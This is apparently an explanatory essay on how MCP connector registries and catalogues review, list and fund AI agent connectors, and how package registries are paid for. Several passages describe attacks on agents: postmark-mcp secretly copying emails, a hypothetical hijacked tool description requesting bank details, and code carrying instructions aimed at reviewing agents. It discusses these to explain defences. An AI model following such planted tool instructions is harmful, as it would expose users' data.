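The official registry is a metaregistry, which stores descriptions of connectors and links to the code or service, but not the code itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry is intended mainly for subregistries. These catalogues copy its entries, perhaps once an hour, and add their own selection, ratings or checks.

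Suppose a programmer, Ana, has written a local connector that files invoices with another company's accounting service. Following the Model Context Protocol project's publishing guide, she first puts the code on npm in a package that includes the connector's registry name, such as io.github.ana/invoices. She then writes a description file, server.json, with the same name, a short summary, a version number and the name of the npm package. Next she signs in through GitHub to prove that she controls the account "ana". When she submits the file, the registry's software checks that the registry name in it matches the one in the package and adds the entry.

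To use a name beginning with com.example, Ana would have to prove that she controls the domain example.com, for instance by adding a record to its settings. For a remote connector, she would enter a web address instead of a package.

These checks show that one person controls both the name and the package, but not that the accounting company approves of the connector or that its code is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp, the connector that secretly copied users' emails, could have passed them with a personal GitHub account, but not under Postmark's domain. The name can therefore help users tell an official connector from a stranger's, if they know to check it.

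### What the official registry removes

The maintainers of the MCP Registry remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. They keep servers that are buggy, have security vulnerabilities or duplicate others, and they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but usually leave the description available, so that subregistries can see the change and delete their own copies. Publishers can appeal a removal on GitHub.

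The number of new entries helps explain this policy. Wang and colleagues found 49,562 records in the registry on 24 October 2026, counting only the latest version of each server. That is nearly double the 25,423 servers in Sinha's August census, although some of the records may be deleted entries. The increase works out to more than 400 a day, and reviewing 400 servers for ten minutes each would take about 67 hours.

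Even the rule against broken servers is hard to enforce at this scale. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 remote servers from active entries and found 40 unreachable on 24 October. A month later, 119 were unreachable, including 34 of the original 40, though some of the 119 may have been down only briefly.

The maintainers rely on package registries such as npm and subregistries such as GitHub's for closer checks. But npm's controls mainly defend against malware and stolen accounts, and GitHub's registry listed only about 97 connectors in May 2026. A connector that no subregistry selects may never be reviewed for quality or security flaws.

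The Model Context Protocol registry opened in September 2025 and is still in preview, so its maintainers may change its format or reset its data. The project's *Registry Charter*, from April 2026, set no date for a stable version of the registry's programming interface and ruled out ranking servers on users' behalf.

The permissive approach has changed little since the launch, when the maintainers already left selection to subregistries. But the Model Context Protocol project's launch announcement included impersonating a legitimate service as an example of what users could report for removal. The current policy doesn't list impersonation as a reason for removal, though an impersonator that steals data would still count as malware.

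### GitHub's and Docker's catalogues

GitHub selects the connectors in its registry by hand. The registry opened with entries from companies such as Figma, Postman and HashiCorp, and from the open-source community. To apply, Ana would publish her connector in the official registry and then email GitHub's partnerships team, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*.

At the launch, GitHub said that connectors in the official registry would later appear in its own registry automatically. This had not happened by mid-2026. A developer who posts as Wolfe-Jam had published six connectors in the official registry and repeatedly asked how to get them into GitHub's. GitHub eventually replied that it still chose new entries by hand, and only new versions of connectors already on its list were added automatically. The reply did not include any selection criteria.

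GitHub sorts its list by stars and community activity. It tells users that thousands of stars combined with a verified organisation such as Microsoft are a strong sign of quality, but stars were a weak guide to security in Kraishan's census.

Docker makes software for running programs in containers, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach on a computer. Its catalogue has more than 300 connectors. Ana would submit a description and a link to her code, and Docker's staff would review both. The code must have a licence that lets others use it freely. Docker would then build the connector from one exact version of the code and sign the result so that users could verify where it came from.

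Docker (2025) also describes a program that checks each night for new code from connectors' authors and proposes an update for each connector that has changed. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI read the changes and report risky behaviour, and a critical finding blocks the update. Because malicious code could contain instructions aimed at these agents, they work in containers without passwords or direct internet access.

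In December 2025, Docker's staff still read the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically. The agents had found mistakes with security consequences but nothing malicious, so it was unclear how well they would detect a deliberate attack. Docker cites postmark-mcp as an example of why its agents examine what code does as well as searching for known flaws.

Docker pays for these reviews, and Ana would not have to resubmit the connector after each change. But Docker cannot build or pin the code of a remote connector, because another operator runs it. According to Docker's documentation, Docker builds and signs every local connector in the catalogue, but its contributors' guide lets publishers supply their own builds, which lack these signatures.

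### Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories

Anthropic's directory accepts remote connectors directly, but local ones only as part of a larger package called a plugin. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a connector. The publisher provides the connector's web address, documentation, a privacy policy and a support contact, and promises to keep the connector secure and working. Anthropic requires separate tools for reading and changing data, and accurate descriptions with no hidden instructions to the model. It does not accept connectors that transfer money or generate images with AI.

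An automated scan checks each submitted connector, and those that pass normally appear with a "Community" label. Anthropic may then choose connectors it considers highly useful for a "Verified" review, in which staff test every tool. Publishers cannot apply for this review, so connectors that already have many users are likely to get the closest scrutiny. Anthropic warns that even the Verified label is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards.

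OpenAI asks for more at the start. It verifies the publisher's identity and control of the server's domain. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires a video, five examples of requests the connector should handle and three of requests it should not. If users have to sign in, the publisher sets up a test account for the reviewers. The submission goes through automated checks and then to a review team.

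Even if Ana prepares all of this, a registry could still reject her connector because it uses another company's service. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* rule out plugins that mainly act as "unofficial connectors to third-party services". Anthropic requires a connector to use an interface that its publisher owns or has a legitimate right to pass requests to. These rules make it harder to impersonate a company, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. They also exclude honest individuals who build a connector because the software vendor hasn't made one.

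OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own reviews, while publishers pay for preparation and for running their servers. Some of the preparation costs the same however many users a connector has. If it took two days at $100 an hour, it would cost $1,600, or about 5 cents per user for a connector with 30,000 users and $53 per user for one with 30.

### Private company registries

A company can set up its own registry of approved connectors. It may include private connectors, which the official registry does not accept, such as one to the company's customer database. An employee or team asks for a connector, and the company's security staff decide what to check. They may scan the code, ask the vendor questions or limit the connector to one department.

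Companies can build such a registry themselves or buy one. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes how companies can host a registry on Microsoft's cloud or run one independently. An administrator can treat the list as advice or allow only the connectors on it. Docker lets companies build their own list from its catalogue, and other vendors sell similar products, including the one described in JFrog's *From Agentic Risk to Agentic Confidence*.

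According to GitHub's documentation, employees can get around a private registry's restrictions by editing configuration files, and the software matches connectors only by name or ID. GitHub offers a separate allowlist that can also match a connector's web address or the command that starts it.

Registries also need upkeep. Google previewed a registry with MCP support in December 2025 and ended that support on 30 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes*. A newer Google product, Agent Registry, was generally available by then, but customers of the old registry had less than eight months before they had to switch.

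Under this model, even an obscure connector can get reviewed, because a company that needs a tool has reason to check it even if few others use it. But each company pays for its own review and usually keeps the results private. If 30 companies each spent $1,600 reviewing the same connector, they would spend $48,000 in total on work that one reviewer could do for $1,600. The maintainer benefits only if the companies report the flaws they find, and still has to fix them.

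### How Debian separates packagers from authors

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers have developed since 1993. Each program in Debian has a packager, who may have no connection with the program's author. The packager adds build instructions, a list of dependencies and licence details to the author's source code. A packager without upload rights needs an approved Debian developer to check the work and upload it. Another team then examines new packages, especially their licences, before they enter Debian.

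Programs normally enter Debian's "unstable" edition first. After several days without serious problems, they can move to "testing", which becomes the new "stable" edition about every two years. Programs in stable mostly stay at the same version, and packagers or Debian's security team add security fixes to that version. In 2024 the xz backdoor reached unstable and testing but was discovered before it could reach stable.

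When a Debian packager leaves, other volunteers can mark the package as orphaned to show that it needs a new packager. A quality-assurance group can make urgent repairs in the meantime, and Debian may remove the package if serious faults remain. If the program's author leaves instead, the packager can still repair Debian's copy, though for a complicated program this may be too much work for one volunteer.

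Packagers can also introduce mistakes. In 2006 a Debian packager changed OpenSSL in a way that made the encryption keys it generated easy to guess. Nobody disclosed the problem until 2008. The change affected Debian and systems based on it, but not the original OpenSSL.

Debian's method would suit some local connectors, but it fits poorly with those that depend on a fast-changing outside service, because a version left unchanged for two years may stop working. Packagers cannot take over a remote connector unless they have its code and somebody pays to run it.

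Labour is also a limit. If each connector needed 20 hours of a packager's time a year, covering 300 connectors would take 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time people. Covering all 49,562 records in the official registry would take about 550 people. Debian relies mainly on volunteers for this work, so its method spreads the work among more people but does not determine who pays them.

Docker's catalogue is the closest of the current connector catalogues to the Debian model, because Docker builds many connectors itself and checks new code before distributing it. But repairs to a connector's own code still come from its author, so if the author stops making them, Docker's nightly program finds no updates.

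### What happens when an approved connector changes

A review covers a connector only as it was on the day of the review. Later changes are hard to see in the official registry because, as Kraishan found, it does not record tool definitions (each tool's name, description and input fields).

Suppose Ana's connector is remote and an attacker takes it over. The attacker could change the description of its "create_bill" tool to ask for the user's bank details as well, without changing the registry entry. A review can also go out of date quickly. Of the servers that changed their registry entries, at least half first did so on the day they were published.

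Kraishan proposes that the registry store the tool definitions for each version and publish the differences in a form that software can read. A client could then compare a server's live tools with the approved ones and warn the user of any changes. As of April 2026, the registry's charter did not list this among its planned work.

The registry might not be able to check the definitions itself. In November, 275 of the 1,000 servers in Wang and colleagues' sample required a sign-in to show their protocol version. A server can also offer different tools to different clients, depending on the features each client supports. Publishers would therefore have to submit the definitions, and clients would have to compare them with what the server offers. Even then, a tool such as postmark-mcp can start copying emails without a change to its description.

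Another proposal is to ask users to consent again when a connector's endpoint moves to a different host. Kraishan counted 441 such moves among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, over at most eleven months. At that rate, a person with ten connectors would see about one prompt every two years, or somewhat more often, because many servers had not been listed for the full period. Prompts for every change of wording would be much more common, and users might start approving them without reading them.

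Anthropic already has a similar safeguard. When a publisher changes the address in its listing, existing users stay connected to the old one. To switch, they have to remove the connector, add it again and sign in, according to Anthropic's *Connectors directory*. An attacker who changed the listing therefore could not redirect existing users unless they reconnected. But if the publisher turns off the old server, the connector stops working until users switch. The safeguard also does not protect users if an attacker takes over the server at its existing address.

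Kraishan's third proposal, pinning, would not need a change to the registry. The first time a person uses a connector, the client records its host and, for a local connector, a fingerprint of the package. It warns the user if either changes later. Like a lock file, pinning can delay security fixes as well as attacks, and it gives no protection if the first version was malicious.

OpenAI pins tool definitions for the connectors in its directory. It scans each server daily and publishes changes that pass automated checks. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition. New tools stay unavailable until they pass the checks. Publishers must contact support to change a server's address.

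These rules are looser than before. OpenAI used to lock all tool names and descriptions until the publisher resubmitted the connector for review, according to guidelines quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on its developer forum. Automated approval saves work for publishers and reviewers, but it relies on the scanner to catch harmful changes. Tool calls still go to the publisher's live server, as a reply in another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, points out. The publisher can therefore still change what a tool does, even though OpenAI controls what the model reads about it.

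### Who gains and who loses from strict selection

Strict selection should reduce some risks, since identity checks make impersonation harder and functional tests catch tools that don't work. Its effect on hidden security flaws is less clear, because nobody appears to have compared flaw rates in strict and open catalogues. Use is so concentrated that careful review of a few hundred connectors could still benefit most users.

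Strict selection leaves out most of the long tail. GitHub's and Docker's catalogues together have about 400 entries, less than 1% of the number in the official registry. A safe, well-maintained specialised connector may be missing because nobody at GitHub or Docker has considered it.

Selection also gives platforms power over the people who build connectors. In its guidelines, OpenAI expects plugins to do something its own products don't, so a plugin could become ineligible if OpenAI adds the same feature. It also forbids developers from selling subscriptions or other digital products through a plugin, which removes one way for maintainers to fund upkeep. OpenAI has reasons for such rules, including protecting users from unwanted sales, but it competes with some of the developers whose plugins it judges.

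People can sometimes use a connector that a directory doesn't list. In Claude, a user can add an unlisted remote connector if they know its address. But Claude can suggest connectors from the directory during a conversation, and unlisted connectors miss these suggestions. Anthropic also ranks the directory's connectors by usage, which makes those that are already popular easier to find.

Open listing avoids these barriers and lists Ana's connector alongside those of large companies, but her users have to judge the code themselves or trust her. Most cannot read code, and visible signs such as stars or a recent update are poor guides to security. Anthropic's two labels are a compromise. They let a little-known connector into the directory but warn users that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

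Catalogue operators could also choose which connectors to review more closely based on potential harm instead of popularity. Anthropic and OpenAI already require publishers to label tools that can delete or overwrite data. Using those labels and the permissions a connector requests, reviewers could examine a little-known tool that can delete a company's files before a popular one that only reads public documentation.

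## Who pays to run the registries

Writing a package and distributing it have separate costs. Extra users add little to a maintainer's work, but a registry has to send out every copy and check every upload for malware. In a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM software conference, Michael Winser of Alpha-Omega, which also funds PHP's security team, argued that software's cost per use falls towards zero as it gains users, while registries' costs keep rising because people ask more of them. A company can therefore fund a registry without paying any package authors.

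### What a package registry costs

OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), an open letter from registry operators, puts the cost of running the public registries at millions of dollars a year. The operators expect to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026. If the annual cost were $10 million, each download would cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Most registries rely on one company or a few donors. Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, compares several registries in *Open Source infrastructure deserves a business model*. The table combines his account with statements from the operators.

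| Registry | Who runs it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit | Hosting donated by Fastly, Amazon and Google, plus grants |
| npm (JavaScript) | GitHub, which Microsoft owns | Its owner |
| NuGet (Microsoft's .NET) | Microsoft | Its owner |
| Maven Central (Java) | Sonatype, a software security company | Its owner |
| Packagist (PHP) | A private company | Sales of a paid version for companies' private code |
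| RubyGems (Ruby) | Ruby Central, a nonprofit | Sponsors and contributions from businesses |
| Open VSX (code editor extensions) | Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit | Members' dues, sponsors and, since 2026, fees from large users |

Few of these registries publish a budget. RubyGems asked businesses for $2,500 to $5,000 a year each and needed about 110 to cover its operations, which implies a cost of $275,000 to $550,000 a year. Drupal's infrastructure costs about $3 million a year, but that includes code hosting and automated testing as well as delivery. Microsoft does not report npm's costs separately.

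PyPI pays nothing for bandwidth, the capacity to send data to users, because the network company Fastly donates it. According to Buytaert, replacing a sponsor that withdrew would cost the Python Software Foundation tens of thousands of dollars a month. The registries are short of people. Winser estimated that 25 to 30 people in total run all the registries. One registry, which he hinted was Rust's crates.io, had seven people, of whom Alpha-Omega paid for two and the rest were volunteers. Alpha-Omega budgets two years ahead for the staff it funds, so that they don't lose their jobs immediately if its own donors withdraw.

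The people who run the registries restore lost accounts, settle disputes over names, fix the registry's software and remove malware. Most funding for maintainers doesn't reach little-known tools, but this work does, because a malware scanner can check a package with ten users as easily as one with ten million.

npm once tried to support itself as an independent company. The Register (2019) quoted C. J. Silverio, its former chief technology officer, on the difficulty of charging for something that npm had taught people to expect for free. "Does the industry ever go backwards from free to paid?" she asked. GitHub bought the company the following March. By then the registry held 1.3 million packages and served about 75 billion downloads a month, according to the technology writer Vivian Voss.

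### How automated builds and AI raise the load

Companies often run automated builds many times a day, and each build may download every dependency again unless the company uses a cache, which keeps local copies of packages already downloaded. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) cites an example from Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, in which a misconfigured build bypassed a department store's cache and the store's 60 developers generated more traffic than cable-modem users worldwide. Sonatype sells caching software, so it has an interest in such stories, but The Register's *Open source isn't a tip jar* also reports concentrated demand, with fewer than 1% of internet addresses accounting for 82% of the demand on Maven Central.

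AI adds to this traffic. Downloads are growing by 30 to 50% a year while funding stays flat, according to OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), which attributes most of the growth to coding agents. At 40% a year, traffic doubles about every two years. Publishing is growing too. PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025, about 360 a day, and was gaining nearly 900 a day by May 2026. By September, 1.8 million malicious packages across the registries had needed human analysis and removal that year, more than in all of 2025.

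Open VSX had the steepest increase. It distributes extensions for code editors built on the open parts of Microsoft's VS Code, and AI editors such as Cursor use it by default. Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's executive director, told Open Source Security (2026) that the registry took five years to reach 50 million downloads a month. About a year and a half later, it was at 600 million. Much of this growth came from people switching to AI editors, so it doesn't measure how much agents download on their own.

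The foundation's staff for Open VSX grew from one person to the equivalent of eight in a year. Milinkovich said most of the extra cost came from security rather than bandwidth. The foundation had previously relied on users to report anything suspicious, but large companies expected much more once their own programmers used the extensions.

### The 2025 statement and the 2026 commitment

In September 2025, eight organisations published a joint statement, reproduced in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). The signatories were Alpha-Omega, the Eclipse Foundation, the OpenJS Foundation, the OpenSSF, Packagist, the Python Software Foundation, the Rust Foundation and Sonatype. GitHub and Microsoft, which own npm and NuGet, did not sign.

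The statement proposed three ways to raise money: partnerships in which companies pay in proportion to their use, paid tiers with better performance for heavy users, and extra services such as usage statistics. It specified no sum and left each registry to choose. It also argued that maintainers would benefit indirectly, since foundations that no longer had to subsidise registries could spend more on the people who write the code. But that depends on the foundations spending the savings this way.

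In May 2026 the operators formed a working group under the Linux Foundation to develop these ideas. In their second letter, they acknowledged the appeal of charging per download but asked more broadly for paid services and funding that grow with demand.

The companies responded on 16 September. The OpenSSF's governing board, which includes large technology companies, declared that it supported sustainable funding models and that its members "intend to participate in them as enterprise customers". *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) lists GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype among the signatories. The declaration does not oblige them to pay and sets no amount, but the wording matters because they agreed to be customers of the registries rather than donors. Three of them also belong to groups that run registries, so they could end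 up paying one another as well as the nonprofits.

### How Open VSX charges companies

The Eclipse Foundation had already begun charging. It had first asked companies for donations, but too few gave. In July 2025, its Open VSX registry went offline for a time, and companies whose products depended on it called the foundation, many for the first time.

The foundation now sells a service-level agreement, a contract that promises a level of reliability. Paying companies use the same registry as everyone else. The foundation approaches companies that make more than three requests a second, or 10,800 over an hour, and exempts open-source projects. Individual developers don't pay, and the foundation says it has heard no complaints from them.

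Fewer than about twenty companies account for most of the use, which makes the cost easier to share. If each of the eight staff costs $200,000 a year, twenty companies could pay for all of them with $80,000 each a year. Because the companies are few and each would know that its product might fail if the registry did, they would avoid much of the free-rider problem that a connector's 3,000 scattered users would face.

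Milinkovich also said that many companies find an invoice easier to approve than a donation and cut donations first when money is short. But the Eclipse Foundation has more than 100 staff and a commercial subsidiary in Germany that signs the contracts. Smaller foundations would have to build that capacity before they could charge anyone.

None of the fee goes to the authors of the extensions. It pays for delivery and security checks.

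### Laurie Voss's levy

Laurie Voss, who co-founded npm's original company, wants registry fees to pay maintainers as well. In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, Voss (2026) argues that thirty years of voluntary schemes have failed because asking for money doesn't scale. He cites Tidelift's surveys, in which 60% of maintainers were unpaid in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

He borrows an idea from evolutionary biology to explain why this doesn't change. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a mix of behaviours that persists because no individual gains by behaving differently. In software, he argues, the stable strategy is to let anyone use the code for any purpose without payment. If a project charges or restricts use, it loses users to one that doesn't. The system survives because new maintainers replace those who burn out. But packages now become essential within weeks and attackers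 exploit flaws within days, so maintainers can no longer keep up by working in their spare evenings.

Voss gives four examples of licences that asked for more:

- Facebook attached patent conditions to React, a toolkit for building web pages. In 2017 the Apache Software Foundation banned that licence from its projects, WordPress announced that it would drop React, and Facebook switched to an unrestricted licence within weeks.
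- Elastic restricted its search software in 2021 to stop Amazon selling it as a service. Amazon made a free fork, and Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024.
- HashiCorp restricted Terraform, a tool for managing servers, in 2023. A fork moved to the Linux Foundation, and IBM later bought HashiCorp.
- Redis restricted its database in March 2024. The large cloud companies backed a fork within about a week, and Redis restored an open-source licence in May 2025.

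Elastic and Redis are his best evidence, because both companies reversed course. The React dispute was about patents rather than payment, and HashiCorp's sale to IBM is not an obvious failure. All four projects also had users rich enough to maintain a fork. A little-known connector might have no such users, so its author could restrict the licence without provoking a fork. But its users could switch to another connector or have an AI agent write one, which would leave the author no better off.

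Voss concludes that companies should pay for the delivery of packages instead of the code. Companies already pay JFrog, Docker and Sonatype to supply packages reliably. He proposes that registries charge companies for supply and automatically pass a share to the maintainers whose packages make the service valuable. Dusted Codes defends automatic payment by pointing out that few people donate to cancer research, but almost everyone pays for medical treatment through taxes and national insurance.

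An earlier service, PayDevs, offered something similar through a separate registry. Individuals would pay $12 a year and companies $1,800, and PayDevs would take a fee and divide the rest by package popularity, according to the programmer who posts as coderbyheart. He welcomed the idea but saw practical problems. If an open-source project used a package from the paid registry, everyone who contributed to the project would need an account, and a company's software might fail if somebody forgot to renew a subscription. A levy on companies at the existing registries would avoid the problem for open-source contributors.

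### What a little-known tool would receive

The effect of a levy on the long tail depends on how registries divide it. Suppose they passed $100 million a year to maintainers in proportion to downloads. With 10 trillion downloads, a package would earn

payment = $100,000,000 × (its downloads ÷ 10,000,000,000,000),

or $1 for every 100,000 downloads. The table applies this rate to software from earlier sections, assuming that recent download rates continue for a year.

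| Software | Downloads a year | Payment a year |
|---|---|---|
| semver, a common npm package | 52 billion | $520,000 |
| The MCP SDKs together | 8.5 billion | $85,000 |
| All the connectors with install counts on AgentMarketIndex | 1.2 billion | $12,000 |
| A connector with 1,500 downloads a week, like postmark-mcp | 78,000 | 78 cents |
| An average connector outside the top 200 | 7,200 | 7 cents |

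If each connector costs $6,000 a year to maintain, which is an invented figure, all the connectors together would get enough to maintain two. A larger levy wouldn't solve the problem, because the registries would have to distribute more than $8 trillion a year to give the average connector outside the top 200 its $6,000. A remote connector would get nothing, however many people used it, because nobody downloads it.

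The levy could still help connectors indirectly by paying for the SDKs and packages they contain. The semver payment would cover several full-time maintainers, though a package that small may not need them.

Paying by download would also reward people for inflating the count. A program that downloaded a package once a second would add 31.5 million downloads a year, worth $315. A hundred copies on different computers would earn $31,500, and since the fund is fixed, that money would come from other maintainers. An author could also split one package into ten that require each other, so that every installation counted ten times. Misconfigured builds would distort the payments by accident. Registries would have to pay people to detect fraud, which would leave less for maintainers.

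Counting paying companies instead of downloads would make fraud harder and favour smaller tools. Suppose each company contributes $10,000 a year to the fund and the registry divides it equally among the 2,000 packages the company uses. Each package would receive $5 from each company, so a connector with 30 such users would get $150 a year. That is only 2.5% of its upkeep, and authors would still gain from splitting their packages into smaller ones.

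It would also require a reliable record of what each company uses. Vlad Miricioiu, who directs the Software Stewardship Lab, tried to trace companies' dependencies so that they would know whom to pay. He explains in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that the records had many gaps. For example, a package may contain another program in compiled form without listing it. Registry data would also miss that program, so its author would receive nothing.

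### Whether companies could avoid the charge

In his FOSDEM talk, Winser described several ways registries could charge and how people would avoid paying. If registries charged for bandwidth, companies would cache more. Winser recommends caching for security, and it reduces the load on registries, but it would also remove the income. If registries sold subscriptions, people would share accounts. If they charged for each package, people would copy the packages, as open-source licences allow. Publishers faced with a fee might set up their own registries, leaving users to judge which were safe. Winser also did not see companies asking to pay for extra features.

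Maven Central's experience supports him. When Sonatype limited heavy users' requests, the traffic changed its pattern, and staff had to keep finding new sources.

Voss answers that companies already pay for supply at this layer. But much of that money goes to vendors of private storage and security tools, and the nonprofit registries receive little of it. To collect his levy, registries would have to persuade the vendors to share their income or take customers from them. Winser warned that a public registry selling security services would compete with private companies, and that it is hard to justify charging for protection that everyone needs.

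Open VSX is better evidence that some companies will pay even when they could avoid it. Anyone can run a copy of the registry's software, but a company that did would have to attract or copy extensions from about 9,000 publishers and check them itself. Open VSX's customers also appear to value a shared registry that none of their competitors owns. However, they have paid for only a short time, and the fee buys them something they need. Adding a share for maintainers would raise the price without improving the service, giving companies more reason to leave.

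Charges could also shut out people who can't afford them. A threshold like Open VSX's protects almost all individuals, because one person rarely makes three requests a second. But a university or charity that runs many automated builds could exceed it and would need an exemption. PayDevs' $12 a year would have been a much greater barrier, especially for students in poor countries.

Registry owners would gain power as well as money. If npm collected the levy, its owner, Microsoft, could set the price that its competitors pay and the rule that determines which maintainers earn a living. An independent body could set both instead, but only if Microsoft agreed to follow its decisions.

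### Control of the official MCP Registry

Buytaert argues that whoever funds infrastructure ends up controlling it, and that spreading the funding more widely also spreads control. Automattic, the largest company in the WordPress business, pays for most of WordPress.org's infrastructure and so controls it. The FAIR project, backed by the Linux Foundation, built an independent way to distribute WordPress add-ons. The software worked, but the project's organisers stepped back when no hosting company would commit money.

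Robertson (2026), in *What does open source sponsorship buy*, notes that sponsors of one project get a seat on its board, while sponsors of another only have their logo displayed. A project's rules can therefore limit what its funders control, although the funders can still withdraw their money.

The official MCP Registry is cheaper to run than npm or PyPI because it stores only descriptions of connectors. Its main expense is people's time. The Model Context Protocol project's April 2026 charter lists four active members in the group responsible for the registry. One of the two leads works at Stacklok and the other at PulseMCP, which runs its own connector catalogue. The other two members work at TeamSpark and Ravenmail. All four companies are small. The former members from Anthropic and GitHub have emeritus status. People may have joined or left since April.

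The group meets for half an hour a week and aims to keep the registry online 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. In April it had not yet assigned anyone to automate the monitoring.

The charter does not identify who pays for the servers. The Linux Foundation provides infrastructure for MCP as a whole, which may include the servers. If it does, the money ultimately comes from the members of the Agentic AI Foundation, including Anthropic and OpenAI, while small firms contribute much of the labour.

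The division of power partly fits Buytaert's argument. The leads set the group's priorities and decide most technical questions with its members. But to change the specification or take on a new kind of work, they need approval from MCP's core maintainers, several of whom work for large AI and cloud companies. For example, the small firms could not start hosting connectors' code or charging for access without that approval.

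A levy based on downloads would also raise little here. People mostly find connectors through subregistries, so the official registry has no count of how often connectors are installed or called. It could charge the subregistries, whose operators include GitHub. These operators, like Open VSX's customers, may be few enough to share the cost, and a modest fee could pay for a full-time moderator. But an operator that didn't want to pay could copy the list from another subregistry.

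The Eclipse Foundation plans to add MCP servers to Open VSX, a registry that already has paying customers and a security team. People who write these servers would then have a registry with enough money to check their code, run by a foundation whose largest customers make AI coding tools.

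## Connectors paid for by software vendors or by their users

Three other arrangements fund the code more directly than registry fees do. A software vendor can maintain a connector to its own product, a host can charge users for access, or an agent can pay for each call.

### How GitHub and Slack replaced the early connectors

In 2025 Anthropic archived 13 of its 20 original connectors, according to *Awesome MCP Servers*, a blogger's ranking of 65 connectors. The remaining seven mostly do general jobs such as reading files or converting time zones, and the Model Context Protocol project describes them as teaching examples rather than finished products.

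GitHub took over its own connector early, working with Anthropic in April 2025 to rewrite the original, keeping all the old functions and adding new ones (GitHub, 2025). By September it also ran a hosted version, which let users sign in instead of creating an access key by hand (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub (2026), the hosted version supported the July 2026 protocol change five days before the change was released. Four months later, most of the remote servers that Wang and colleagues could classify still supported only the old protocol.

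Slack took longer to provide its own connector. Zencoder, which makes AI coding tools, took over the original Slack connector. In May 2025 Slack promised its own for that summer, but did not make it generally available until February 2026 (Slack, 2026).

A vendor's takeover of a connector protects only the users who find out about it and switch, because the old connectors remain available. In May 2026 a programmer who posts as weiseer (2026) found that the original npm packages for GitHub, Slack, PostgreSQL and Google Drive had gone more than a year without a release. According to a notice on the archive, reproduced by Glama, nobody will fix security flaws in them. Yet the MCP project's own page has used the old GitHub and PostgreSQL packages in its sample configuration, while listing both connectors as archived further up.

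### Why a vendor pays

A vendor can profit from a connector it gives away. Suppose an accounting company makes $200 a year from each customer, and its connector costs $6,000 a year to maintain, the invented figure used earlier. The connector pays for itself if it wins or keeps 30 customers, or 1% of its users if it has 3,000. The money comes in through ordinary subscriptions, so the company doesn't have to collect a separate $2 a year from each user.

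GitHub's hosted connector works with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with paid plans. Slack says tool calls and searches by agents grew 25-fold between October 2025 and February 2026, though it gives no starting number. Slack wants companies to run their agents through its product, so it has reason to publicise such growth.

Staff at a vendor also know about changes to the vendor's service before they happen, so they can update the connector at the same time. An outside author may learn of a change only when calls start to fail.

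All 37 vendor connectors in the blogger's ranking were maintained. Of the other 28 connectors, nine were maintained, 14 were experimental and five were abandoned. The blogger chose the list by hand and left out much of the market, so the ranking can't show how often vendors neglect their connectors. The abandoned connectors were old Anthropic examples or community projects that a vendor had later replaced, so some developers may have stopped because nobody needed their connectors any more.

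The incentive is weaker for small vendors. An accounting company with only 200 customers would have to win or keep 15% of them to cover the same $6,000.

### Where vendors leave gaps

Some software has no vendor in the usual sense. PostgreSQL and SQLite are free databases, and Anthropic archived its connectors to both. Companies that sell PostgreSQL hosting have a reason to build a replacement connector, but a specialised scientific database may have no companies selling hosting for it.

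Other software vendors have not built connectors for their products. Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers*, a list of 95 connectors checked in October 2026, includes only community-built connectors for the note-taking program Obsidian and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Both connectors were updated in August or September, so their maintainers were still active. The Obsidian connector also needs a separate community plugin, so its users depend on two volunteer projects.

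A vendor has even less reason to pay for a tool that helps customers use or move to a rival's product. If a bookkeeper wants a tool that compares invoices in two competing accounting services, neither company gains much by maintaining it. An agent can sometimes compare the invoices using a separate connector to each service, but only if both vendors provide the necessary commands.

Vendors can also restrict outside connectors while promoting their own. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced both the company's connector and new limits on outside apps. Companies may now sell apps built on Slack's interface only through Slack's marketplace, where its staff review them. Apps distributed elsewhere can read at most 15 messages a minute, so reading 9,000 messages takes ten hours. The Letter Two (2026) reported that the revised terms also forbid developers to index,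 copy or permanently store messages obtained through the interface.

Slack says the limits are meant to stop unreviewed apps from extracting customer data in bulk, which is a real risk. They don't apply to apps that a company builds for its own use, so a company may still be able to run a volunteer's connector as an internal app. But a small business that wants to sell a Slack connector to many companies needs approval from Slack, which is also its competitor.

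### Subscriptions to hosted connectors

The operator of a hosted connector can refuse people who don't pay, which removes the free-rider problem for the hosted version.

Context7, a connector from the software company Upstash, gives coding agents current documentation for programming packages. It was fifth in AgentMarketIndex's December ranking, with 4.7 million installs in 30 days. A free account includes 1,000 calls a month. A paid seat costs $10 a month and includes 2,000 calls, and each additional 1,000 calls costs $5, according to Context7. Fifty paid seats would bring in $6,000 a year, before Upstash's costs for servers and collecting the documentation.

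Most companies that sell hosted connectors already sold another service. Glama's *The State of MCP in 2025* cites Bright Data, Exa and Tavily, which charge for web data or searches and added MCP as another way to use those services. Perplexity likewise bills calls to its search connector at its normal rates, according to Brethof AI. In these cases, maintaining the connector is a small part of the cost of running a larger service.

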